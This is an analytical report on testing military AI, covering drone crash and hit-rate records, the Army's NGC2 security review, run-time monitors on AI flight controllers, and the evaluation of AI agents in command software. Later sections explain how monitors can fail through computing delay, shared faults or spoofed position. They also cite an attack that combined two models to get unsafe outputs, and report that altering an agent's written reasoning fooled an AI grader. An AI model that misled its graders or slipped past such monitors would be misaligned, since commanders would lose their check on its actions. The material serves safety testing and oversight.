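After the first injury, Shield AI's president claimed that no one had been injured "when following trained procedures", according to eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*. A company can keep making that claim by classing every injured person as someone who broke procedure. A navy should count all injuries, because tired people on a moving deck will sometimes break procedure.

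Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet over 18 months. In February 2026, the company paused flights for several weeks to investigate a series of crashes, one of which started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres. Shield AI did not comment on its own fleet but said that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, and that V-BATs had flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

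These figures could all be correct, since a company may fly its own aircraft much harder than customers do. But comparing the two groups requires flight hours for each. If Shield AI's fleet had flown 5,000 hours and lost 50 aircraft, and customers had flown 1,000 hours with 10 mishaps, both groups would have had one loss or mishap per 100 hours.

A test in July 2025 is more relevant to how the software behaves. Two Shield AI employees flew a Cessna near a drone to test the drone's new ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone failed to detect the plane, and the employees had to steer out of its way, according to two people with knowledge of the incident. One employee's young son was also aboard the plane. Shield AI could have tested detection first with a recorded flight or an uncrewed target.

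Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company altered mishap reports to help win military contracts. He also alleges that it told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Shield AI says his claims "lack merit". Whatever the outcome of the case, a buyer can cheaply guard against such misreporting by having its own staff in the control room and copying the raw flight recordings on the day of the test.

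The V-BAT has also had successes. It passed Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024 after eight months of changes, and the company told Fortune that the drone had flown more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified more than 200 targets. Readers can't judge its accuracy from the number of targets, though, without also knowing how many identifications were wrong.

### Helsing's and Stark's strike drones

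The evidence on Helsing's HX-2, a strike drone of the same general kind as the loitering drone, is unusually contradictory. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported on a German Defense Ministry presentation from the previous November. According to Kyiv Post's account of the presentation, only 25 percent of the HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, and the drones lacked components needed for three promised AI functions: midcourse guidance, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance. About 40 percent of the delivered HF-1s, an earlier Helsing drone, were still in Ukraine's inventory.

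If the drones were missing those components, the trial tested the airframe, radio and crew, and provided almost no evidence about the AI. A buyer should check that a promised function is installed before scoring it.

UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that Ukraine paused further orders of the HX-2. Helsing disputed this and said the story relied on an unverified internal document, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. Helsing also said the unit that ran recent front-line tests had requested more than 1,000 additional drones. A Ukrainian pilot who uses the HX-2 in combat told DW that it was harder for the enemy to shoot down.

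*WELT*, Militarnyi's summary of a German newspaper report, says that the HX-2 hit 5 of 14 targets in Ukraine and had problems with its video link, target acquisition and touch controls. Helsing responded that its hit rate had been close to 100 percent in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Army Recognition reports that US soldiers recorded 15 hits and two near misses in 17 engagements during a 2026 exercise in Lithuania.

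Stark, another German company, had a worse start with its Virtus drone. In autumn 2025, Virtus missed both its targets at a British Army exercise in Kenya, and one drone's battery caught fire on impact, The Jerusalem Post reports. It also failed twice in a German trial, where one drone veered off course and came down in a wood. In a statement carried by Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, Stark said that it relied on "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration". By early December, Germany's top military officer, Carsten Breuer, had said that both the HX-2 and Virtus exceeded 90 percent in recent tests (United24 Media).

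The last column of the table gives the true hit rates that are consistent with each result, at 95 percent confidence.

| Trial | Result | Plausible true hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| HX-2 in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 | 13 to 65 percent |
| HX-2 in Lithuania | 15 hits in 17 | 64 to 99 percent |
| Virtus in Kenya and Germany | 0 hits in 4 | 0 to 60 percent |
| HX-2 and Virtus in later German tests | More than 90 percent | Unknown without the number of shots |

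The difference between the hit rates in Ukraine and Lithuania is unlikely to be due to luck. If the true hit rate were the same in both places, a gap at least that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The enemy, the crews, the targets or the software release must have differed in a way that affected the hit rate. A buyer who expects to fight Russia should give more weight to the result from Ukraine, although Helsing may have changed the drone since.

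The Virtus results are even harder to reconcile. If a drone hits 90 percent of the time, the chance that it misses four times in a row is 1 in 10,000. Either Stark greatly improved Virtus within weeks or the later German tests were much easier. Germany has since ordered drones from both companies, so its testers should find out which explanation is correct and whether it holds for the versions that troops receive.

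A hit rate also depends on whether it counts drones that never took off. If a unit takes 100 drones to the front, 25 launch and 9 hit their targets, the seller could accurately report a hit rate of 36 percent, but the rate for all the drones the unit took is 9 percent.

### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The best-documented purchase from one of the newer companies is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a command network that soldiers use for tasks such as planning, tracking friendly forces and operating drones. It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Anduril's Lattice software, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Anduril won a $100 million prototype contract for NGC2 in 2025, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners, and said a version was working in a battlefield test eight weeks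 after the award.

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk". Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes its findings:

- Any authorized user could open every application and all data, regardless of clearance.
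- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that somebody still had to assess.

Chiulli also wrote of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the normal development process had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

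The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the program office and the vendor identify weaknesses quickly and reduce the risk (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He also said that the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks but that one application still needed work (Particle.news, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*). A planned exercise went ahead "without delay" on September 15 (dev.ua, *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*).

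In the Army's defense, a security review is supposed to find security gaps in a prototype before troops depend on it, and programmers can add access rules quickly. But ten days was very little time to examine more than 600 possible vulnerabilities in three applications, even if many were false alarms. The missing log also mattered beyond security, because if a command program proposed a bad target, investigators might be unable to establish who had seen the proposal or approved it.

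Later tests were more encouraging. In December 2025, the Army's 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, although some software was "not quite ready", according to The Washington Times (2025). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that Army evaluators found that a test in January and February 2026 validated key capabilities. They also found the communications links resilient, but the test had not fully stressed them. They left simulated communications failures and system vulnerabilities for later tests, even though a command network matters most under attack.

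On June 22, the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead NGC2's common data layer, which supplies information to the applications. NGC2's largest test came a month later, when about 10,000 soldiers went to the Mojave Desert. The hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications left out data that soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

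Security has apparently improved since the prototype, whose users nobody could monitor. Axios reports that every application now undergoes code scans and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it. However, most of the public evidence comes from the Army and its vendors.

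The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" on July 29. The division's commander called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). In August, GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed fielding schedule beyond fiscal 2027 nor an estimate of the program's total cost, although it had a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

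In October 2026, Anduril won a five-year Army contract, worth at most $1.8 billion, to extend NGC2 to more units. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the base period is worth $162.8 million and will bring the data layer to I Corps, a Pacific-focused command based in Washington state. The base period is only 9 percent of the maximum, so the Army can apparently still make later spending depend on results. It should do so, because I Corps may have units thousands of miles apart and unreliable communications. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on NGC2. The prototype was only months old when that year ended, but an independent public evaluation would now be valuable.

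### The argument for failing early

Anduril, Stark and their defenders answer most of these reports by saying that their method is meant to involve frequent failure. Anduril says that "we do fail … a lot" and that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that testing to failure helped America build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union, and that explosions should happen on a test range instead of a battlefield. General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, said some failures in the desert during the NGC2 test were "good". Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established competitors were trying to undermine the company.

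They are right about development, where a company that flies a drone until it breaks learns more than one that repeats easy flights. The redesign of the Ghost after its trouble in Ukraine is an example. A buyer who punished every crash would also encourage companies to avoid hard tests or hide the results.

But the argument holds only where the people at risk have agreed to take part in a test. Ukrainian soldiers who received the first Ghosts needed working drones, and a child in a Cessna could not meaningfully consent to a trial of collision avoidance. Anduril was also describing Altius as battle-ready before the crashes at Eglin, so it cannot reasonably excuse them by calling the drone experimental.

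The argument can also become impossible to disprove if the company treats a hit as evidence that its product works and a miss as evidence that its method works. A buyer can avoid this by agreeing on a target with the company in advance, such as no more than one crash per 500 flight hours by release 10, and then asking for the number of crashes and flight hours for each release. A falling crash rate under equally hard conditions would be strong evidence that the method works.

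Failing early also exposes some faults much better than others. Everyone notices when a drone falls 8,000 feet. If a drone's software misidentifies a decoy truck as a tank and the drone dives on it, the video may look like a success, and nobody will fix the fault unless someone checks how the software identified the target.

Anduril cites the view that an 85 percent solution today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That is often true for finding tanks, but a drone that spared only 85 percent of ambulances would attack 15 out of every 100.

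### What the public record can support

The published incidents show that particular faults occurred, but not how reliable a company's products are. Suppose one company's systems fail 5 percent of 2,000 tests, and another's fail half of 200. Each company has 100 failures. If reporters learn of five from each, the two companies will look equally bad, although the second company's systems fail ten times as often.

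The sources also have reasons to be selective about what they disclose. Competitors and dismissed employees may gain from publicizing a failure, while a company seeking investment will announce its successes. Customers often say nothing. Ukraine's armed forces, for example, told Reuters that the effectiveness of weapons was restricted information. A military that has just bought a drone may also be reluctant to admit that the drone performs badly.

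For these reasons, nobody can use the record to rank Anduril against Helsing, or the newer companies against the primes, but it is more useful for deciding what to test. Several of the problems arose where different companies' products had to work together, as when BlackSea's boats ran another company's autonomy software or NGC2 hosted outside applications. The cases are too few to prove a general pattern, but they justify testing the exact combination that troops will use, particularly after either company updates its part.

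The strike-drone results count hits and misses, but their largest gap is that none of them includes how often a drone flagged a civilian vehicle or another forbidden object. Before the next order, a buyer could require the seller to list every attempted launch, including failed ones, with the software release, conditions, objects in view and outcome. Companies that run thousands of tests a year should already have most of this information.

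## Limits and monitors that work while the system is in use

Some faults will get through any test a buyer can afford, so the buyer also needs ways to limit the harm those faults do in service. One is run-time assurance, in which a simple program monitors a complicated controller, such as the loitering drone's AI software. When the controller proposes an action, the monitor checks whether it would break a fixed limit. If it would, a proven backup takes over.

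### How a monitor decides when to act

US Air Force F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same arrangement works whether the main controller is a person or a neural network.

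*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simple version of the rule. The monitor predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If that state is safe, the action goes ahead unaltered. Otherwise, the backup's action replaces it.

A state is safe only if the backup can still keep the vehicle within the limit from there on. A car going 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is already unsafe, even though it hasn't hit the wall, because no driver could stop it in time.

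The backup also needs to bring the vehicle to a state where it can safely remain. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so its backup might turn away from the boundary and circle. The battery will eventually run out, so the monitor must reserve enough charge to reach a place where the drone can ditch.

### How far from the boundary the drone must turn

Suppose the loitering drone flies straight at its boundary at 50 m/s. It needs half a second to react and then turns at 45 degrees of bank. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of a level turn as

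R = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the radius is 2,500 / 9.81, or about 255 m. The drone also covers 25 m while it reacts. The monitor therefore has to act about 280 m from the line.

A drone that starts its turn at 280 m just touches the line as it comes parallel to it, so 280 m is the minimum distance. The table shows how changing each assumption alone affects this distance.

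| Assumption | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Original example | 280 m |
| Bank of 60 degrees instead of 45 | 172 m |
| Speed of 60 m/s instead of 50 | 397 m |
| Reaction time of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5 | 330 m |
| Wind of 10 m/s blowing toward the line | 370 m |
| Position error of up to 100 m | 380 m |

The last row matters most in war. If an enemy feeds the drone a satellite position that is a kilometer off, the monitor can work perfectly and still let the drone cross the real boundary. The monitor needs a second source of position, such as motion sensors or a comparison of the ground with a stored map.

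A drone approaching at a shallow angle needs less room. If its path makes an angle γ with the line, it needs R(1 − cos γ) plus the reaction distance times sin γ. At 30 degrees, that is about 47 m. A monitor that always acted at 280 m would needlessly stop the drone from searching near the edge of its area.

### The barrier condition

A monitor that acts only at the last moment has to command a sudden, hard turn. It may also switch back and forth between the main controller and the backup, which can wear out the machinery that moves the control surfaces. Designers can avoid both problems with a barrier condition, which restricts the drone gradually.

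Let h be the safety margin, meaning the distance to the line minus the room the drone needs to turn away. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 100 m may shrink by at most 50 m/s, and a margin of 50 m by at most 25 m/s. A margin that starts above zero can get closer and closer to zero but never falls below it.

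With this value of α, the drone can fly straight at the line at full speed until it is 380 m away. If it were still heading straight at the line at 330 m, it would have to bank at least 27 degrees, and at 280 m it would need the full 45 degrees. A smaller α makes the drone start turning earlier and more gently, but reduces the area it can search.

### Why only the monitor needs proof

Every command must pass through the monitor, whichever software produced it. To show that the drone stays inside its boundary, engineers therefore have to prove that the monitor detects the danger in time, the switch works, and the backup turn succeeds. They don't have to prove anything about the recognition model or the code that plans the search. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that this proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when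 the controller changes.

This saves a lot of work when there are 26 releases a year. For the retrained release 15, the buyer could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the monitor's files are unchanged, run a few flight checks, and keep the rest of the boundary evidence.

Testers can also test the monitor separately from the AI. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes a hypothetical flight test in which the monitor supervises a scripted controller as well as a neural network. A script can repeatedly fly the drone toward the boundary, which a well-behaved AI controller might never do, and the results do not depend on any release of the AI.

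A release can invalidate the evidence for a monitor without changing the monitor's code. Suppose release 17 raises the drone's top speed from 50 to 60 m/s, but the monitor still acts 280 m from the line. The drone would cross the line by about 117 m. Even at 50 m/s, it would cross by 50 m if a larger recognition model shared the monitor's computer and delayed the monitor by one second. The buyer should therefore record the speed, weight, sensor accuracy and computing delay that the proof assumes, and check each release against that list. Running the monitor on a separate computer would prevent the recognition model from delaying it.

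The monitor can also have the same mistake as the software it checks. A monitor that used the same wrong weight and balance figures as the autopilot in the General Atomics crash would have predicted the wrong flight path.

False alarms are a more mundane threat. The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The order makes sense because pilots could turn the system off, and one said during its development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make them do so. A drone has no pilot on board to turn the system off, but a unit whose drones keep turning back for no reason may set a much larger boundary than the mission needs. Testers should count needless interventions as well as missed ones.

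### The X-62A test aircraft

The best-known trial of these ideas with AI pilots took place on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Calspan, an engineering company that works on the aircraft, says the original flight computer stays in place beside the experimental software. The aircraft can disengage that software if it detects unsafe commands, and so can a safety pilot on board.

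AI software flew the X-62A on 12 test flights in December 2022. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the aircraft's "safety trip system" let the team update the AI and fly it again within hours. In 2023, the AI flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

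That comes to almost 5,000 changed lines per flight, which suggests that a team with independent protections can change flight software much faster than a traditional program would. But those protections included trained people in the cockpit, and a loitering drone has no one aboard. The line count is also a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behavior changed, since one line can matter more than a thousand others.

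In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested an automatic monitor on the same aircraft. The monitor used a method related to the barrier condition. It blended the pilot's commands with a backup turn, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrank. A human pilot tried to fly through a boundary, a floor at 18,700 feet, and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The monitor held those limits in all 14 test scenarios over five flights.

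The results also show where such a proof can fail. The software was set to limit the force on the pilot to four times gravity (4 g), but the measured force briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded less simply than the mathematical model assumed. The model also left out wind. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A wider safety margin and better tuning could fix these small problems. Still, 14 successes alone rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent, so confidence has to come mostly from the analysis. Singletary also heads a company that is turning the method into products.

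A human was at the controls in the September tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes using a similar monitor on a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

By late 2025, the Air Force was giving the X-62A new sensors and computers to test AI in more complicated missions (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*). In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had practiced evading missiles in the X-62A, again with test pilots aboard to disengage the AI if needed (The Aviationist, 2026).

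In April 2026, AI software used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. D'Urso (2026) notes in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the public learned of the tests only on August 4. A parallel set of tests added AI software from an outside company and improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler does not say in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* how many times those rules had to intervene, which would be the most useful result for a buyer.

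The approach has also spread to more ordinary aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that AI had flown a converted F-16 in Florida without changes to the jet's core software. A pilot can switch between human and AI control. More such aircraft would help because there is only one X-62A. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for X-62A flights in fiscal 2027 and 2028, though the organizers had planned to choose three research scenarios.

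### Watchdogs for trained models

A boundary monitor checks where a vehicle is going, while a watchdog estimates whether a trained model is about to perform badly. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a watchdog together with guardrails, its term for monitors that enforce hard limits.

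Researchers used data from a small satellite in orbit to test a watchdog that forecasts a neural network's performance. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun came too close for the network to do both, and it correctly turned the sensor away from the chosen direction. The watchdog's forecast had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes earlier.

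This result is promising, but it comes from a single, fairly easy case. The Sun moves slowly and predictably, whereas an ambulance may drive out from behind a building two seconds before the loitering drone starts its dive. The paper also leaves a full analysis of its guardrails to later work.

The watchdog is a statistical model that engineers fit to simulation data. It links patterns of activity inside the neural network to the network's performance, and it flags situations unlike those in the simulations. Because it relies on activity inside the network, it is much more sensitive to updates than a boundary monitor. When the drone's maker retrains the recognition model for release 15, those patterns may change, so the maker would have to refit the watchdog and the buyer would have to retest it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues expect AI on spacecraft to receive periodic updates, trained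 on the ground with new data, but acknowledge that concrete steps for verifying these updates are not yet established.

A watchdog could still be worth having on the drone. Suppose the recognition model wrongly flags 1 percent of ambulances as targets, and the watchdog stops the attack in 80 percent of those cases. The combined failure rate falls to 0.2 percent. Testers would need 1,497 trials without a failure to show that the pair stays below that rate, about five times as many as they would need for a 1 percent rate. The watchdog will also stop some correct attacks. If it stopped 10 percent of them, a drone that recognizes 95 percent of armored vehicles would attack only 85.5 percent of them.

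### What a simple monitor cannot check

The boundary monitor is simple because a formula can check a distance. A program that could reliably tell an ambulance from an armored vehicle would itself be a recognition model, and the buyer would need to test it on as many ambulances as the original model.

Simple rules and signals do not remove the difficulty of identifying targets. A rule against attacking vehicles with a red cross requires software that can recognize a red cross under mud. Ambulances could carry radio beacons, which a simple monitor could detect, but beacons fail, as happened when a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado. An enemy could also put copies of the beacons on its tanks.

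A monitor can, however, reduce how often the recognition model could make a fatal mistake. It can keep the drone away from hospitals and busy roads, end its search at a set time, or prevent it from diving in certain areas unless an operator is watching. The fleet that would meet 50,000 ambulances in a war needed about 150,000 clean trials to support a limit of one wrongful attack. If boundaries kept 98 percent of those ambulances out of the drones' reach, the fleet would meet only 1,000, and the acceptable failure rate would rise to 0.1 percent, which testers can show with 2,995 clean trials.

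This is probably the most valuable thing a monitor can do for the ambulance claim, but it depends on knowing where the ambulances will be. If the front moves and the ambulances take a new road, the drones will meet more of them without any change in the software. The boundaries also protect any tanks inside the closed areas, so commanders will want to shrink those areas. Someone outside the unit that wants the attack should have to approve any such change.

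### Watching the system in service

Once the drone is in use, the buyer has to check whether these assumptions still hold. Officials on three of the ten military AI projects that GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects after fielding. For a drone that operates through jamming, monitoring also has to work without a reliable radio link.

Logs are the hardest part for a strike drone because a successful attack destroys both the drone and its log. An hour of video at 2 megabits per second is 900 megabytes, which would take more than eight days to send over a weak link of 10 kilobits per second. A short record with one still image, the model's score, the position and the release number might be 20 kilobytes and take 16 seconds to send. The drone should send this record as it closes on a target, through a nearby drone if necessary. Operators can download full logs by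 cable from drones that return.

Some records will still be missing, and the buyer must not assume that the attacks without records were free of errors. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 attacks and receives records of 600, and three of those 600 attacks hit the wrong vehicle. The error rate among the recorded attacks is 0.5 percent. If nobody knows what happened in the other 400, the rate for all the attacks could be anywhere from 0.3 to 40.3 percent. The attacks without records are also likely to differ from the rest, because they happened where jamming was heaviest.

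The logs should include every intervention by the boundary monitor, just as the designers of Auto GCAS required a record of each automatic recovery. If the monitor turned the drone back twice per 100 flight hours under release 14 and eight times under release 15, the drone's behavior has changed, even though it may never have crossed the boundary.

**Staged release** means giving new software to a few drones before the rest. The buyer might install release 15 on 100 drones, switch off their ability to dive, and fly each of them twice a day for three days. Those 600 flights would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears once in 100 flights. A fault that appears once in 1,000 would have only a 45 percent chance of showing up, and if the buyer lost half of the reports to jamming or damage, the chance of learning about it would fall to 26 percent. The buyer should therefore extend the release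 after a set number of flights with complete logs, rather than a set number of days. The next stage could allow attacks in areas without civilian traffic.

**Rollback** should work without a link. Each drone, or the crew's computer, can store the previous approved release so that the crew can restore it by cable before launch. The drone should accept only versions on a signed list, because an enemy who knew of a weakness in release 9 might try to reinstall it. The crew should be able to restore an old recognition model without restoring an old boundary, since the front may have moved.

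**Incident reporting** has to work in both directions. A crew that stops its drone from diving on an ambulance can send a short report to the Senate committee's proposed incident repository when the link returns, or give it to a driver. Sending a warning back to the units is more urgent, because other drones may repeat the mistake until their crews hear of it.

A short, digitally signed broadcast can carry that warning without any reply from the units, but some units will miss it. The buyer could therefore make each release's approval expire after two weeks unless the crew renews it by radio or from a memory card. A complete shutdown at expiry would endanger a unit that was cut off and under attack. A better option would be to let an expired release keep working only in areas the buyer had already approved as free of civilian traffic, with the boundary monitor enforcing the restriction.

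## Testing AI agents in command software

A boundary monitor enforces whatever boundary it receives. In command software, an AI agent could draw that boundary, choose which loitering drones to launch and select the reports an officer sees first. If the agent drew the boundary around the wrong road, the drones would search that road even if the monitor worked correctly.

### How agents enter command systems

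An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases, maps and messaging programs. It is usually built around a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which reads and produces text. Another program passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, stores notes and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described Anthropic's model Claude, as the Pentagon used it on classified networks in March 2026, as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It was not connected to any weapons. In June, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and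 colleagues, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

Military staff also build agents themselves. Air Force Times (2026) reported that developers had used Claude to create agents that sift large amounts of data. An agent that one office builds for its own use may have no release number or test plan, so testers may not know it exists.

Suppose an officer types, "Stop the armored column before it reaches the river, and stay clear of the hospital." The agent looks up sightings, checks which loitering drones are ready, draws a search boundary and submits the plan for approval. The agent is much harder to test than the drone. One reason is that the instruction is ambiguous, since "clear of the hospital" could mean 200 meters or two kilometers.

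Tools make an agent harder to test. An agent that makes five calls, each to any of ten tools, has 100,000 possible sequences of calls. Adding two more tools raises that to 248,832, even if the model stays the same. Mistakes can also accumulate over a long plan. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and any wrong step spoils the plan, 82 percent of 20-step plans will be sound, but only 61 percent of 50-step plans.

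### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test behind each practice, arriving at eight in four groups. Five hypothetical command scenarios illustrate how agents make these assumptions harder to rely on.

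**Testers can specify the system.** The three assumptions in this group are that testers can divide behavior into classes and sample each one, that they know the inputs in advance, and that the list of connected tools and systems is fixed. In one scenario, an agent that allocates forces might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or removing the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who sampled only the harmless one would miss the dangerous one.

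In a naval scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of nearby ships and aircraft and chooses which sensors to query. Its inputs therefore depend partly on its own judgment of what information is missing. In a coalition scenario, an ally's agent joins after certification and brings new connections and different rules of engagement.

AI agents may be less stable than testers assume. Testers assume that repeated trials are comparable, that evidence remains valid until someone declares a change, and that the objective stays fixed. But two staffs using the same planning agent on the same problem may receive different plans. The naval agent passes its own inferences to the next watch along with the observations, so its behavior can change without the new version number that marked the loitering drone's retrained release.

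An agent that coordinates several levels of command may also reorder priorities on its own. An observer may not be able to tell whether the agent responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted.

Testing each agent separately can miss failures that appear only when the agents work together. For example, a planning agent may delegate supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each may return a sound plan based on different troop positions and timetables, and the contradiction appears only when the planning agent combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3 percent when attacking the models individually.

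**A person can supervise it.** The supervisor needs to understand the agent and have time to intervene. If the force-allocation agent makes 60 proposals an hour, an officer has one minute for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had before shooting down the Tornado. A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that the officer has stopped reading them.

### Which claims current methods can meet

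Richard and colleagues see the argument that test evidence applies in the field as the weak part of an agent's assurance case. They derive ten narrower claims from the first three groups of assumptions. They leave supervision for later work, because it requires studies of human operators and a stable baseline to compare them with.

They do not grade the ten claims, so the last column below is a judgment based on the methods and limits they describe.

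| Claim | Useful method | Main difficulty | Can a buyer support it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a defined role and operating conditions | Sample scenarios from a written mission limit | The enemy may create conditions nobody listed | Yes, for a narrow role |
| Testers can recognize a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Grade each recorded step | Labeling is expensive and AI graders make mistakes | Partly |
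| Software checks dangerous actions against rules first | Put a checker between the model and its tools | Many military judgments do not reduce to rules | Yes, for simple rules |
| Testers can distinguish a real change from normal variation | Repeat runs from the same starting state | Slow changes can become part of the baseline | Yes in a laboratory, partly in service |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge it | Replay runs and alter one stored note at a time | Logs show what the agent read, not what affected it | Partly |
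| Corrections reach every decision that used false information | Trace and repair dependent records | The agent may act before the correction arrives | Not yet |
| Testers can explain how a team differs from its separate agents | Test the whole team in several arrangements | Differences can be smaller than normal variation | Partly |
| Testers can examine messages between agents | Distort messages and measure the effects | Ordinary language has no exact specification | Partly |
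| Testers can trace failures and see how they spread | Plant known errors | A false but plausible message can pass the checks | Partly |
| Testers can detect new abilities or goals in a team | Monitor changes in behavior | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds | Not yet |

The rule checker is the most useful of these for the hospital example. Before the command program sends a boundary to the drones, ordinary code can measure the boundary's distance from every hospital on a protected list and reject the plan if any is within one kilometer. Like the drone's boundary monitor, this check does not depend on which model wrote the plan. It cannot protect a field hospital missing from the list or determine whether attacking the column is worth the risk to civilians.

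Grading an agent's steps needs more caution. A second AI model can read thousands of records, but it can be fooled. In work cited by Richard and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Testers should therefore give most weight to what the agent queried, changed and sent, and have people check a sample of the grades.

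### Does passing a test justify trust in the field?

Richard and colleagues argue that even if an agent passes every required test, testers can't conclude that it will behave the same way in service. They are right about an agent that keeps its memory, gains new tools and works with a changing team, because after a month the officer is using a different system from the one the tester examined.

The argument is weaker for a more restricted agent. Variation between runs does not by itself invalidate a test. The steps within a run affect each other, but if testers restore the same memory and surroundings before each run, they can count each run as one trial. If the agent produces no forbidden plan in 299 independent runs, they can rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence for that kind of task and starting state, as they could for the drone. The calculation no longer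 applies once the agent carries memories from one task to the next.

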